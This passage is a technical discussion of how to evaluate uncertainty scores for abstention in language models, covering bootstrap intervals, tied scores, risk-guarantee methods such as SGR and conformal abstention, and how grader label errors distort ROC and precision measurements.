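Some versions, such as the one in *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* (2026), redraw the two classes separately. Dowd, Blette and colleagues (2024) write in *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* that this suits studies that fix the size of each class by design. In a test of abstention, the number of correct answers varies from sample to sample, so redrawing whole questions makes more sense.

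The second step is easy to leave out. An evaluator might keep the original threshold and compute an ordinary interval for the share of 600 correct answers below it. This ignores the fact that the threshold itself is an estimate. The variance of the measured TPR has two parts, approximately

TPR(1 − TPR)/(number of correct answers) + slope² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(number of wrong answers),

where the slope is that of the ROC curve at the chosen FPR. For Score A at an FPR of 1%, the slope is about 5.5. The first part alone gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, and both parts together give 2.9. The threshold matters most where the curve is steep, which is usually the low-FPR region.

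Dowd and colleagues tested both kinds of interval on simulated data with a known ROC curve. With 60 cases in each class, nominal 95% intervals contained the true TPR this often:

| FPR | True TPR | Average estimate | Threshold treated as known | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27% | 10% | 22% | 37% | 40% |
| 2.15% | 30% | 33% | 60% | 91% |
| 6.7% | 50% | 52% | 72% | 96% |
| 41.4% | 90% | 89% | 89% | 98% |

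The bootstrap works well except at the lowest FPR, 0.27%, where it fails badly and the TPR estimate is more than twice the true value. With 60 negatives, the smallest step in FPR is 1.7%, so the estimate at 0.27% is just the TPR before the first false positive. A test with 400 wrong answers likewise cannot measure TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, because its smallest step is 0.25%.

In face matching, *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) finds that the Wilson interval, a non-bootstrap method, contained the true error rate more often than intended at every false-accept rate tested. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), on predicting loan defaults, warns that bootstrap intervals for AUROC become less reliable when one class has six or fewer cases, or when scores tie. A model that answers 97% of 200 questions correctly gives only six wrong answers, few enough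 for this warning to apply.

Some versions of the bootstrap do better than the simple one above, although no correction can make up for confident errors missing from a small sample. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found that intervals from a bias-corrected version, BCa, contained the true AUROC and average precision more often than the simple version's at all nine sample sizes. For the F1 score of language-model classifiers, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the simple version rarely reached even 90% coverage with 30 to 100 cases, and that adding pseudo-counts (small artificial counts) helped.

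Recall at a fixed precision needs the same procedure, with the threshold recomputed in each sample, and can be even less stable. Score B meets a 98% precision target with 240 correct answers and 4 wrong ones. In nearly a third of bootstrap samples, those four errors appear often enough to push precision at that threshold below 98%. The evaluator then has to use a stricter threshold, and recall can be almost anywhere between zero and 40%, depending on where the errors rank.

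To compare two scores on the same answers, the evaluator should use the *paired* bootstrap, which computes both results on each redrawn sample and records the difference. A sample with unusually hard questions tends to affect both scores, so much of the variation cancels out. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) applied this method to an image classifier that made 708 errors on 10,000 test images. Two scores based on the classifier's output, the highest class probability and the entropy, differed in AUROC by 0.0003 (95% interval −0.00002 to 0.0007). Either AUROC alone is uncertain by many times that amount.

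A third score combined these two with a measure of how unusual the image was. Its AUROC was 0.042 lower than the two-signal combination's, with an interval from 0.035 to 0.049. The loss came mainly at strict thresholds. The 5,000 most trusted predictions included 8 errors under entropy (an FPR of 1.1%) and 34 under the three-signal score (4.8%). Among the 9,000 most trusted, the counts were 281 and 286. Even with 10,000 images, the interval around entropy's 1.1% runs from 0.5% to 2.2%. The bootstrap accounts only for variation in the choice of test images, so Gogulapati cautions that retraining the classifier could change the result.

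### AURC on small samples

AURC depends heavily on the most confident wrong answers, so small samples affect it too. Zhou and colleagues studied how far the usual estimate of AURC lies from its population value. Each wrong answer's weight depends on its confidence rank in the population, which can only be estimated roughly from a sample. By their formula, the most confident answer in a sample of 1,000 has a weight of 7.5 with a typical error of 1.3, while an answer in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69 with a typical error of 0.03.

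The estimate is biased in small samples but converges on the population value. Zhou and colleagues prove that its error shrinks at least as fast as √(ln *n*/*n*), so quadrupling the number of questions cuts the upper bound on the error by about 45%. In tests on images and product reviews, the estimate's average error fell steadily as the sample grew from 8 to 1,024. The error of SELE, a simpler substitute that other researchers proposed as a lower bound on AURC, sometimes grew.

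In the worked example, the AURCs of Score A and Score B differ by only 0.002. A single wrong answer at the top of the list adds 0.0075 to the AURC, so 1,000 questions are too few to show which score is better by this measure.

### Tied scores

A threshold cannot separate answers with the same score, so the system must give all of them or none. Suppose Score B comes from a model that outputs only four confidence values, 95, 90, 80 and 50, and that its 370 least uncertain answers, 40 of them wrong, all get "95". The strictest threshold that gives any answers has an FPR of 10% and a precision of 89.2%. No threshold that gives answers can achieve an FPR of 1% or a precision of 98%, although the model may separate its strongest answers from its weakest just as well.

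Software that draws a staircase through the list has to put the tied answers in some order, and the choice can transform the left edge of the curve:

| Order of the 370 tied answers | TPR at 1% FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers first | 55% | 0.775 |
| Random, on average | 5.5% | 0.748 |
| Wrong answers first | 0% | 0.720 |
| No ties (the original Score B) | 40% | 0.765 |

If tied answers are sorted with the correct ones first, the rounded score appears better than the original, even though the original contains more information. Keeping the answers in the order of the data file can have a similar effect if that order is related to difficulty. Random order is the fairest choice, and it corresponds to a straight line across the tie. A system can achieve that line on average by choosing among tied answers at random; otherwise, its TPR at an FPR of 1% is zero. Gogulapati averages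 over random orders when computing AURC.

Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, measured how common such ties are. They asked nine language models yes-or-no questions from three benchmarks and obtained 25 usable combinations of model and benchmark. They then counted the distinct confidence levels at which a threshold could be set:

| Score | Median number of levels | Range | Median share of cases at the commonest level |
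|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 6 | 1–13 | 58% |
| Ten sub-questions, combined by a trained formula | 228 | 1–282 | 3% |

On one benchmark, GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence had just two levels.

More levels did not produce a better ranking. The combined score had the better AURC in 10 of the 25 combinations, stated confidence did in 12, and the two tied in 3. Asking the models for three decimal places lowered the area under the precision-recall curve for the yes-or-no label in all six combinations tested, in one case from 0.936 to 0.580. Sun and colleagues conclude that the extra digits were noise.

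Token probabilities gave finer scores from a single call but were available for only two of the nine models. Between 65% and 94% of these values were above 0.99, so a fixed set of 200 thresholds could hardly separate them. Rescaling the values to spread them out raised GPT-4o-mini's coverage at 5% risk from 0–5% to 63–75%. Rescaling did not change the order of the answers, so a system that stored its threshold exactly would have had the higher coverage without it.

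Scores based on repeated sampling also produce ties. Entropy calculated from how often each answer appears in ten samples can take at most 42 values. In the LLaMA3-8B-Instruct pilot study, about 12% of hallucinations had ten identical outputs. A system using this entropy there could not bring its FPR below that rate without withholding every answer or choosing among tied answers at random.

### Thresholds chosen on the test data

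TPR at a fixed FPR and coverage at a fixed risk are both computed at a threshold chosen using the test answers' correctness labels. A deployed system has to fix its threshold before it sees the questions, so it may miss a target that it appeared to meet on the test set. *When should we trust the annotation?* warns that even when a threshold is chosen on separate data to match a target risk, the risk on new data can exceed that target. Score B's first 244 answers include four errors, an observed risk of 1.6%, but the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the true risk is 3.7%.

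An evaluator who tries many thresholds and reports the one that looks best introduces a further bias. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured this bias by drawing simulated studies from a large database. In samples of 100 people, choosing the best cut-off for each sample overstated sensitivity (the share of depressed people whom the test flags) by 6.4 percentage points on average. The average overstatement was 2.2 points with 500 people and 1.8 with 1,000.

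Exact intervals need one dataset for setting the threshold and another for measuring the error rates, as *Standardization of ELISA protocols for serosurveys of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* notes. That study of antibody tests had a single dataset, so it considered only thresholds a whole number of standard deviations above the mean of the negative samples. This restriction made it harder to fit the threshold to chance features of the data.

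Being confident that the true FPR is within a strict limit can require a much lower threshold. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% sure that the true FPR is at most 1% and has 400 wrong answers for calibration. Letting even one of them through gives an upper limit of about 1.2% on the true FPR, so the developer must set the threshold low enough to let none through. If Score B's lowest-scoring wrong answers are evenly spread among the correct ones, this lowers its TPR from 40% to about 10%.

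### Guaranteeing a risk limit

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Geifman and El-Yaniv, introduced a method called *selection with guaranteed risk* (SGR). The user chooses a target for selective risk and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. The method needs a trained model, any uncertainty score, and a calibration set of marked answers that played no part in building either. It then works as follows:

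1. Sort the calibration answers by uncertainty.
2. Set the threshold so that the system accepts half of them, and count the errors among those accepted.
3. Compute an upper limit *b* on the true risk. With *k* errors among *m* accepted answers, *b* is the risk at which *k* or fewer errors would occur with probability δ′, found by solving Σ C(*m*, *j*) *b*ʲ(1 − *b*)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ′ for *j* from 0 to *k*.
4. If *b* is below the target, accept more answers; if not, accept fewer. Move halfway towards the nearest number already tried in that direction.
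5. Repeat about log₂ *n* times for *n* calibration answers, then output the final threshold and its limit.

The method tries several thresholds, and each one increases the chance that at least one limit will be too low. It therefore divides δ by the number of steps to get δ′, which keeps the chance that any limit is wrong to at most δ.

For Score B, with a target risk of 10% and δ = 5%, a calibration set of 1,000 answers requires ten steps, so δ′ is 0.5%. The first five are:

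| Step | Accepted | Wrong | Observed risk | Upper limit | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 107 | 21.4% | 27% | Accept fewer |
| 2 | 250 | 6 | 2.4% | 6.1% | Accept more |
| 3 | 375 | 43 | 11.5% | 16% | Accept fewer |
| 4 | 312 | 23 | 7.4% | 12% | Accept fewer |
| 5 | 281 | 15 | 5.3% | 9.8% | Accept more |

The remaining steps end at about 284 accepted answers per 1,000 questions. Setting the threshold where the observed risk equals the target would have accepted about 354, so the guarantee reduces the number of accepted answers by about 70. Score A's observed risk never falls below 10%, so the method cannot certify any threshold for it. Neither score can be certified at a 1% target, because that would require 528 accepted answers even with no errors.

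The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, because a bad ranking only reduces coverage. It limits selective risk, not FPR, and it does not apply to any single answer.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on CIFAR-10 with δ = 0.1%, using about 5,000 images for calibration and another 5,000 for testing. With a 1% target error rate, the system answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. But the published limits look too low for the stated δ. With about 31 errors among 3,911 accepted calibration images, the equation gives a limit of roughly 1.5%, compared with the reported 0.99%, so a strict application would have accepted fewer images.

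Gogulapati used a variant that fixes all candidate thresholds in advance and divides δ among all 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size. If no threshold qualifies, the method returns "not certified" and the system withholds every answer. This happened to the three-signal score at a 5% risk target with 250 calibration images. With entropy, the system answered 71% of test images after calibration on 250 images and 85% after calibration on 1,000. With 1,000 images, its observed risk was 2.05%, well below the target, because using 315 simultaneous limits makes the method conservative. Yet its FPR was about 25%, because the classifier made few errors to begin with and a 5% risk target was lenient.

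### What newer methods guarantee

*Conformal* methods set a threshold by ranking a new case against calibration cases. Their basic guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the threshold from a particular set may have a higher FPR. At a strict limit, this guarantee differs greatly from the 95% guarantee above. With 400 calibration errors, a conformal threshold for an average FPR of at most 1% can let through three of them, while the 95% guarantee allows none.

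*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold to meet a target coverage. To answer at least 40% of questions after calibration on 1,000, the system uses the 401st-lowest uncertainty score from the calibration set as its threshold. If no scores tie, the chance of answering a new question is between 40% and 40.1%. The method also gives a lower limit on precision, calculated as before by multiplying base accuracy by TPR and dividing by coverage. For Score A at this coverage, the limit is about 90%.

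The limit on precision is less firm than the one on coverage because Xu and colleagues treat accuracy on the calibration set as the model's true accuracy. With 1,000 questions, a measured accuracy of 60% is uncertain by about three percentage points either way. The user also can't choose the precision, only learn what it is likely to be. In the paper's experiments on six datasets, an average of 75% of the answers given were correct.

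*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2026) combines several uncertainty scores. For each score, the method calculates the share of correctly answered calibration questions that look at least as uncertain as the new question. It withholds the answer if any of these shares is small enough, using cut-offs that account for the number of scores and the dependence between them. If the calibration set is large enough, the false-alarm rate stays below a chosen limit with high probability.

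A false alarm here is a correct answer withheld, so limiting false alarms to 5% guarantees a TPR of at least 95% but doesn't limit the FPR. To limit the share of wrong answers that get through, the developer would have to calibrate on wrong answers, which are scarce when the model is accurate.

### When the questions change

All these guarantees assume that the calibration questions and future questions come from the same source. If future questions are harder, selective risk can exceed its limit, because it depends on base accuracy as well as on the score. The SGR threshold for Score B accepts 269 of the 600 correct answers and 15 of the 400 wrong ones, a TPR of 45% and an FPR of 3.8%. If base accuracy falls from 60% to 20% and these two rates stay the same, selective risk rises from 5% to 25%, above the 10% target.

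A limit on FPR would still hold after this change, because FPR depends only on the wrong answers. It would fail if the new wrong answers had lower uncertainty scores than the old ones, which may happen on a topic where the model has learned a common misconception. A new version of the model or a reworded prompt can also change the scores, so either one requires a new calibration.

Such changes can be hard to notice in advance. Gogulapati points out that even a new test set collected in nominally the same way can give a different accuracy. Coverage is easy to monitor because it needs no correctness labels, but it can stay constant while errors increase. Confirming an FPR limit of 1% with 95% confidence requires newly marked answers, including about 300 wrong ones if the system withheld all of them.

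## How errors in the correctness labels distort the curves

A larger test set reduces sampling error but not the share of answers that the grader mislabels. Bootstrap intervals don't account for these labeling errors either, because each resample reuses the same labels.

### How graders mark free-text answers

A *correctness function* compares an answer with a reference answer. The oldest kind counts shared words. ROUGE-L, originally a measure of summary quality, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its usual version, F1, is the harmonic mean of the fraction of the answer that this sequence covers and the fraction of the reference that it covers. The score ranges from 0 to 1, so the evaluator also has to choose a threshold for counting an answer as correct.

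If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1. "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29, because five of its six words are missing from the reference, and it fails the common threshold of 0.3. If the reference is "The capital of France is Paris", the wrong answer "The capital of France is Lyon" scores 0.83 and passes.

Published thresholds for counting an answer as correct range from 0.1 to 1, and the choice can change which uncertainty score ranks highest. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested this on GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to about 11,000 trivia questions. The negative log-probability of the answer had the lowest AUROC of the scores compared when the ROUGE-L threshold was below 0.2, and the highest when it was above 0.8.

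Scoring software can also add errors. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* that widely used code for BLEU, another word-overlap measure, returns zero if either text has fewer than four words. Most reference answers in their datasets had one or two words, so even answers that matched them exactly scored zero.

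Embedding similarity compares meanings instead of words. A neural network turns each text into a vector, and the function measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. This can recognize a paraphrase, but it still needs a threshold. A judging model needs no threshold, because it is prompted with the question, the reference and the answer, and replies yes or no to whether the answer means the same as the reference.

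### Random errors

Suppose a grader flips each mark with probability *p*, whatever the answer's uncertainty. Take one answer marked correct and one marked wrong. With probability (1 − *p*)² both marks are right, and the chance that the score orders the pair correctly is the true AUROC. With probability *p*² both marks are wrong, and the chance is one minus the AUROC. Otherwise the two answers are really of the same class, and the chance is one half. Adding these up gives the formula that Ielanskyi and colleagues derive:

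noisy AUROC = AUROC × (1 − 2*p*) + *p*.

At *p* = 5%, Score A's AUROC falls from 0.827 to 0.794 and Score B's from 0.765 to 0.738. Both move towards 0.5, and Score A stays ahead. Random errors therefore don't favour either score, but they shrink the gap between them and make it harder to detect.

The formula assumes a large test set with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, give a version that drops the second assumption. It simplifies to

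noisy AUROC = 0.5 + (AUROC − 0.5) × (*u* + *v* − 1),

where *u* is the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and *v* is the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. At 60% base accuracy this hardly changes the result (0.792 for Score A). At 90% base accuracy, the same 5% of flips leaves 140 answers marked wrong, of which 45 are correct, and Score A's measured AUROC falls to 0.720. A more accurate model can thus appear to have a worse uncertainty score only because more of its "errors" are grading mistakes.

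### Errors that depend on the score

Label errors can reverse a ranking if they fall mainly on answers that one of the scores finds uncertain. Suppose the grader in the worked example marks 60 of the 600 correct answers wrong:

| Correct answers that the grader marks wrong | AUROC, Score A | AUROC, Score B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.827 | 0.765 |
| 60 at random | 0.784 | 0.730 |
| The 60 that Score B ranks as most uncertain | 0.784 | 0.857 |

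(The last row assumes that Score A ranks these 60 much like any other correct answers.) Score B's measured AUROC now counts these 60 correct answers as detected errors, so it is higher than it would be with perfect labels and exceeds Score A's.

Answer length produces this kind of error in practice. As an answer gets longer, the probability of the whole answer tends to fall, and so does its ROUGE-L F1, as in the Paris example. A long correct answer therefore tends to get a high uncertainty score and be labeled wrong.

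Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty methods under seven correctness functions, on four question-answering datasets and four models with about 7 billion parameters. Changing only the correctness function changed how the methods ranked. Answer length, included as a baseline, was competitive with the real methods when the labels came from word overlap or embedding similarity, but came last when they came from models judging the answers.

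Four people also marked each of 450 answers from one of the models. Models used as judges agreed best with these marks, while many of the word-overlap and embedding functions agreed poorly. The annotators were told to compare each answer with the reference and not to use their own knowledge, so the result supports using models to compare two texts but doesn't test whether the references are right or complete.

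*The Illusion of Progress* gives an example of how far the numbers can move. These are AUROCs for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries:

| Score | ROUGE-L, threshold 0.3 | Judging model |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy has the lowest AUROC of these four scores under ROUGE-L labels and the highest under the judging model's labels. EigenScore and eRank measure how varied the evaluated model's internal representations are, and perplexity is based on the average token log-probability. The paper reports that perplexity's AUROC falls by 45.9%, but it divides the drop by the lower AUROC. Dividing by the original AUROC gives 31%.

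Three annotators then checked 200 Mistral answers, a sample with extra cases where the two graders disagreed. They agreed with about 40% of ROUGE-L's "wrong" labels and 74% of the judging model's. Even the better grader's "wrong" labels were mistaken about a quarter of the time in this difficult sample.

### Choosing a favourable grader

A researcher who may choose the correctness function can make almost any method look good. Ielanskyi and colleagues recorded how often each of 14 methods ranked in the top three across their question-answering tests, first using an average over several judging models and then using whichever grader suited the method best:

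| Method | Average of judges | Most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Least probable token | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Probability of the whole answer | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Answer length | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |

Thirteen of the 14 methods gained something. A researcher can produce the same effect without intending to cheat, by trying a few thresholds and keeping the one that "works."

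As a remedy, they compute the AUROC separately under several judges, which differ in model, prompt or random sampling, and report the average. With one judge, the standard deviation of the result reached 0.04, about as large as many differences between methods. Averaging over four judges halved it, and using more than about ten brought little further benefit. Averaging any four independent draws halves the standard deviation, and they drew at random from 14 stored judgements, so the halving doesn't show that the average is closer to the true AUROC.

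Averaging across judges does not correct for random errors, which pull every judge's AUROC, and therefore the average, towards 0.5. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) point out in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* that averaging also cannot remove an error that all the judges share. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend adding tasks that a program can check exactly without a judge, such as code with unit tests.

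### The effect at a strict threshold

A label error rate too small to matter for AUROC can affect whether a system meets a strict target. Suppose the grader randomly marks 1% of correct answers wrong and makes no other mistakes. At its strict threshold, score B accepts 240 correct answers and 4 wrong ones. The grader marks 2.4 of the correct answers wrong on average, which lowers the measured precision from 240/244 (98.4%) to 237.6/244 (97.4%).

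| Measured for Score B | Perfect labels | 1% of correct answers marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.765 | 0.761 |
| Precision at the strict threshold | 98.4% | 97.4% |
| FPR at the strict threshold | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 40% | 25% |
| Recall at 98% precision | about 40% | 0% |

With a 98% precision target, the evaluator would conclude that Score B can't answer any questions, although the score and the answers are exactly as before. (In a real list, a short stretch at the top might still pass by chance.)

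Label errors distort the left edge most because it contains many correct answers and very few wrong ones. A handful of correct answers mislabelled as wrong can outnumber the real errors there, but they make little difference among the 400 errors in the whole list. The distortion is also greater for the better score, because it ranks more correct answers ahead of its first few errors. Score A's TPR at 1% FPR falls only from 5.0% to 4.7%, because its first 34 answers include just 30 correct ones that the grader could mislabel. Score B's lead at this point shrinks from eightfold to about fivefold.

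Random errors of this kind also limit measured precision. If a grader marks 5% of correct answers as wrong, even a perfect uncertainty score will have a measured precision of about 95%. The problem seems to extend beyond language models, since many of the confident errors on CIFAR-10 that Traub and colleagues examined were images with ambiguous or wrong labels.

### False acceptances and false rejections

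A judging model can make a *false acceptance*, marking a wrong answer correct, or a *false rejection*, marking a correct answer wrong. False acceptances raise measured precision, so the system looks safer than it is. False rejections lower it, so a developer who tunes the threshold to a target precision will withhold more answers than necessary. False acceptances are more dangerous when errors have serious consequences, because the user can't tell from the reported figures that precision is overstated.

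Zhang and colleagues compared five judges with human marks on 300 outputs:

| Judge | Agreement with people | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 91.0% | 1 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92.3% | 21 | 1 |
| GPT 5.5 | 92.7% | 8 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.3% | 11 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.3% | 8 | 6 |

The first two judges have almost the same agreement but make opposite mistakes, so an evaluator can't tell from agreement alone whether the precision estimate is too high or too low. Zhang and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, the strictest of the five judges, and argue that leniency therefore cannot explain the low error rates they report.

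However, strict grading also rejected 25 correct answers, at least 8% of all the correct answers in the sample. If it rejected the same share of Score B's most confident correct answers, the score's measured precision at the strict threshold would be about 90% instead of 98.4%. The true effect could be smaller, since confident answers may be easier to grade, but none of these studies reports judge errors by confidence.

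Other recent checks also found judges that were too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, the judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers (15% of the correct ones) and wrongly accepted 0.9% (3% of the wrong ones). Many of the rejected answers were accurate but less specific than the reference. *ListQA* (2026) compared a judge with people on 3,313 items from model-generated lists. The two agreed on 92.8% of items, and the judge was again slightly too strict.

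Incomplete references explain many false rejections. Feng and colleagues asked annotators to check answers to trivia questions and search queries by looking up the facts themselves. About 30% of the answers that the dataset's reference-based labels marked incorrect were right, while only about 4% of those marked correct were wrong. Judges that see only the reference also undermark correct answers that the reference omits. On 26 such answers, these judges gave average marks of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges that also saw retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78.

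Feng and colleagues also show how false rejections can affect a deployed threshold. In their pilot, exact matching, which requires an answer to be identical to a reference, rejected 42% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. They used these labels to choose how to recalibrate two models' stated confidence. At a threshold of 0.8, the models gave 57 fewer correct answers per 100 with the chosen recalibrations than with raw confidence, and withheld only 8 more wrong ones. In a repeat on new questions, the loss in calibration was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

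False acceptances are rarer in these studies, but each one matters more at a strict threshold because it hides one of very few real errors. If a lenient judge marked two of Score B's four confident errors as correct, measured precision would rise only from 98.4% to 99.2%, but measured risk would halve. The worst case is a misconception shared by the judge and the answering model, because the model is then confident in a wrong answer and the judge marks it correct. Santilli and colleagues warn of a related problem when the same model both judges the answers and helps to compute their uncertainty.

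### Re-reading the most confident answers

Sorting the answers marked wrong by uncertainty and re-reading the most confident ones by hand changes the result more than most checks that take as little work. For Score B with 1% of correct answers mislabelled, this means re-reading about six answers at the strict threshold, of which two or three will turn out to be correct.

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) used automatic labels that recorded only whether an answer had adopted a false claim planted by the experimenters. Judges seemed to raise false alarms on answers that had avoided the claim, but when reviewers re-read 25 of these cases, they found no clear false alarms. In 22 cases the answer contained some other real error, which the label did not cover. In two the label was wrong, and one was unclear.

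Rechecking just the answers marked wrong can only raise measured precision, so the evaluator also needs to look for wrong answers among the confident ones marked correct. A small sample is not enough for a 98% target because, by the rule of three, finding no errors in 60 of these answers shows only that fewer than about 5% are wrong. Score B's strict threshold accepts only 244 answers, so the evaluator can read them all.

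When two scores are compared, the readers should check the confident answers of both without seeing which score ranked an answer highly. Otherwise the corrections may favour one score. Some labels will remain in dispute. Feng and colleagues had two annotators, who disagreed on 44 of 400 answers even after looking up the facts. Feng and colleagues recomputed their main results using one annotator's labels for all the disputed answers, then the other's, and their conclusions held both times. The two versions may well differ at a strict threshold, where two or three labels can decide whether a system meets its target.
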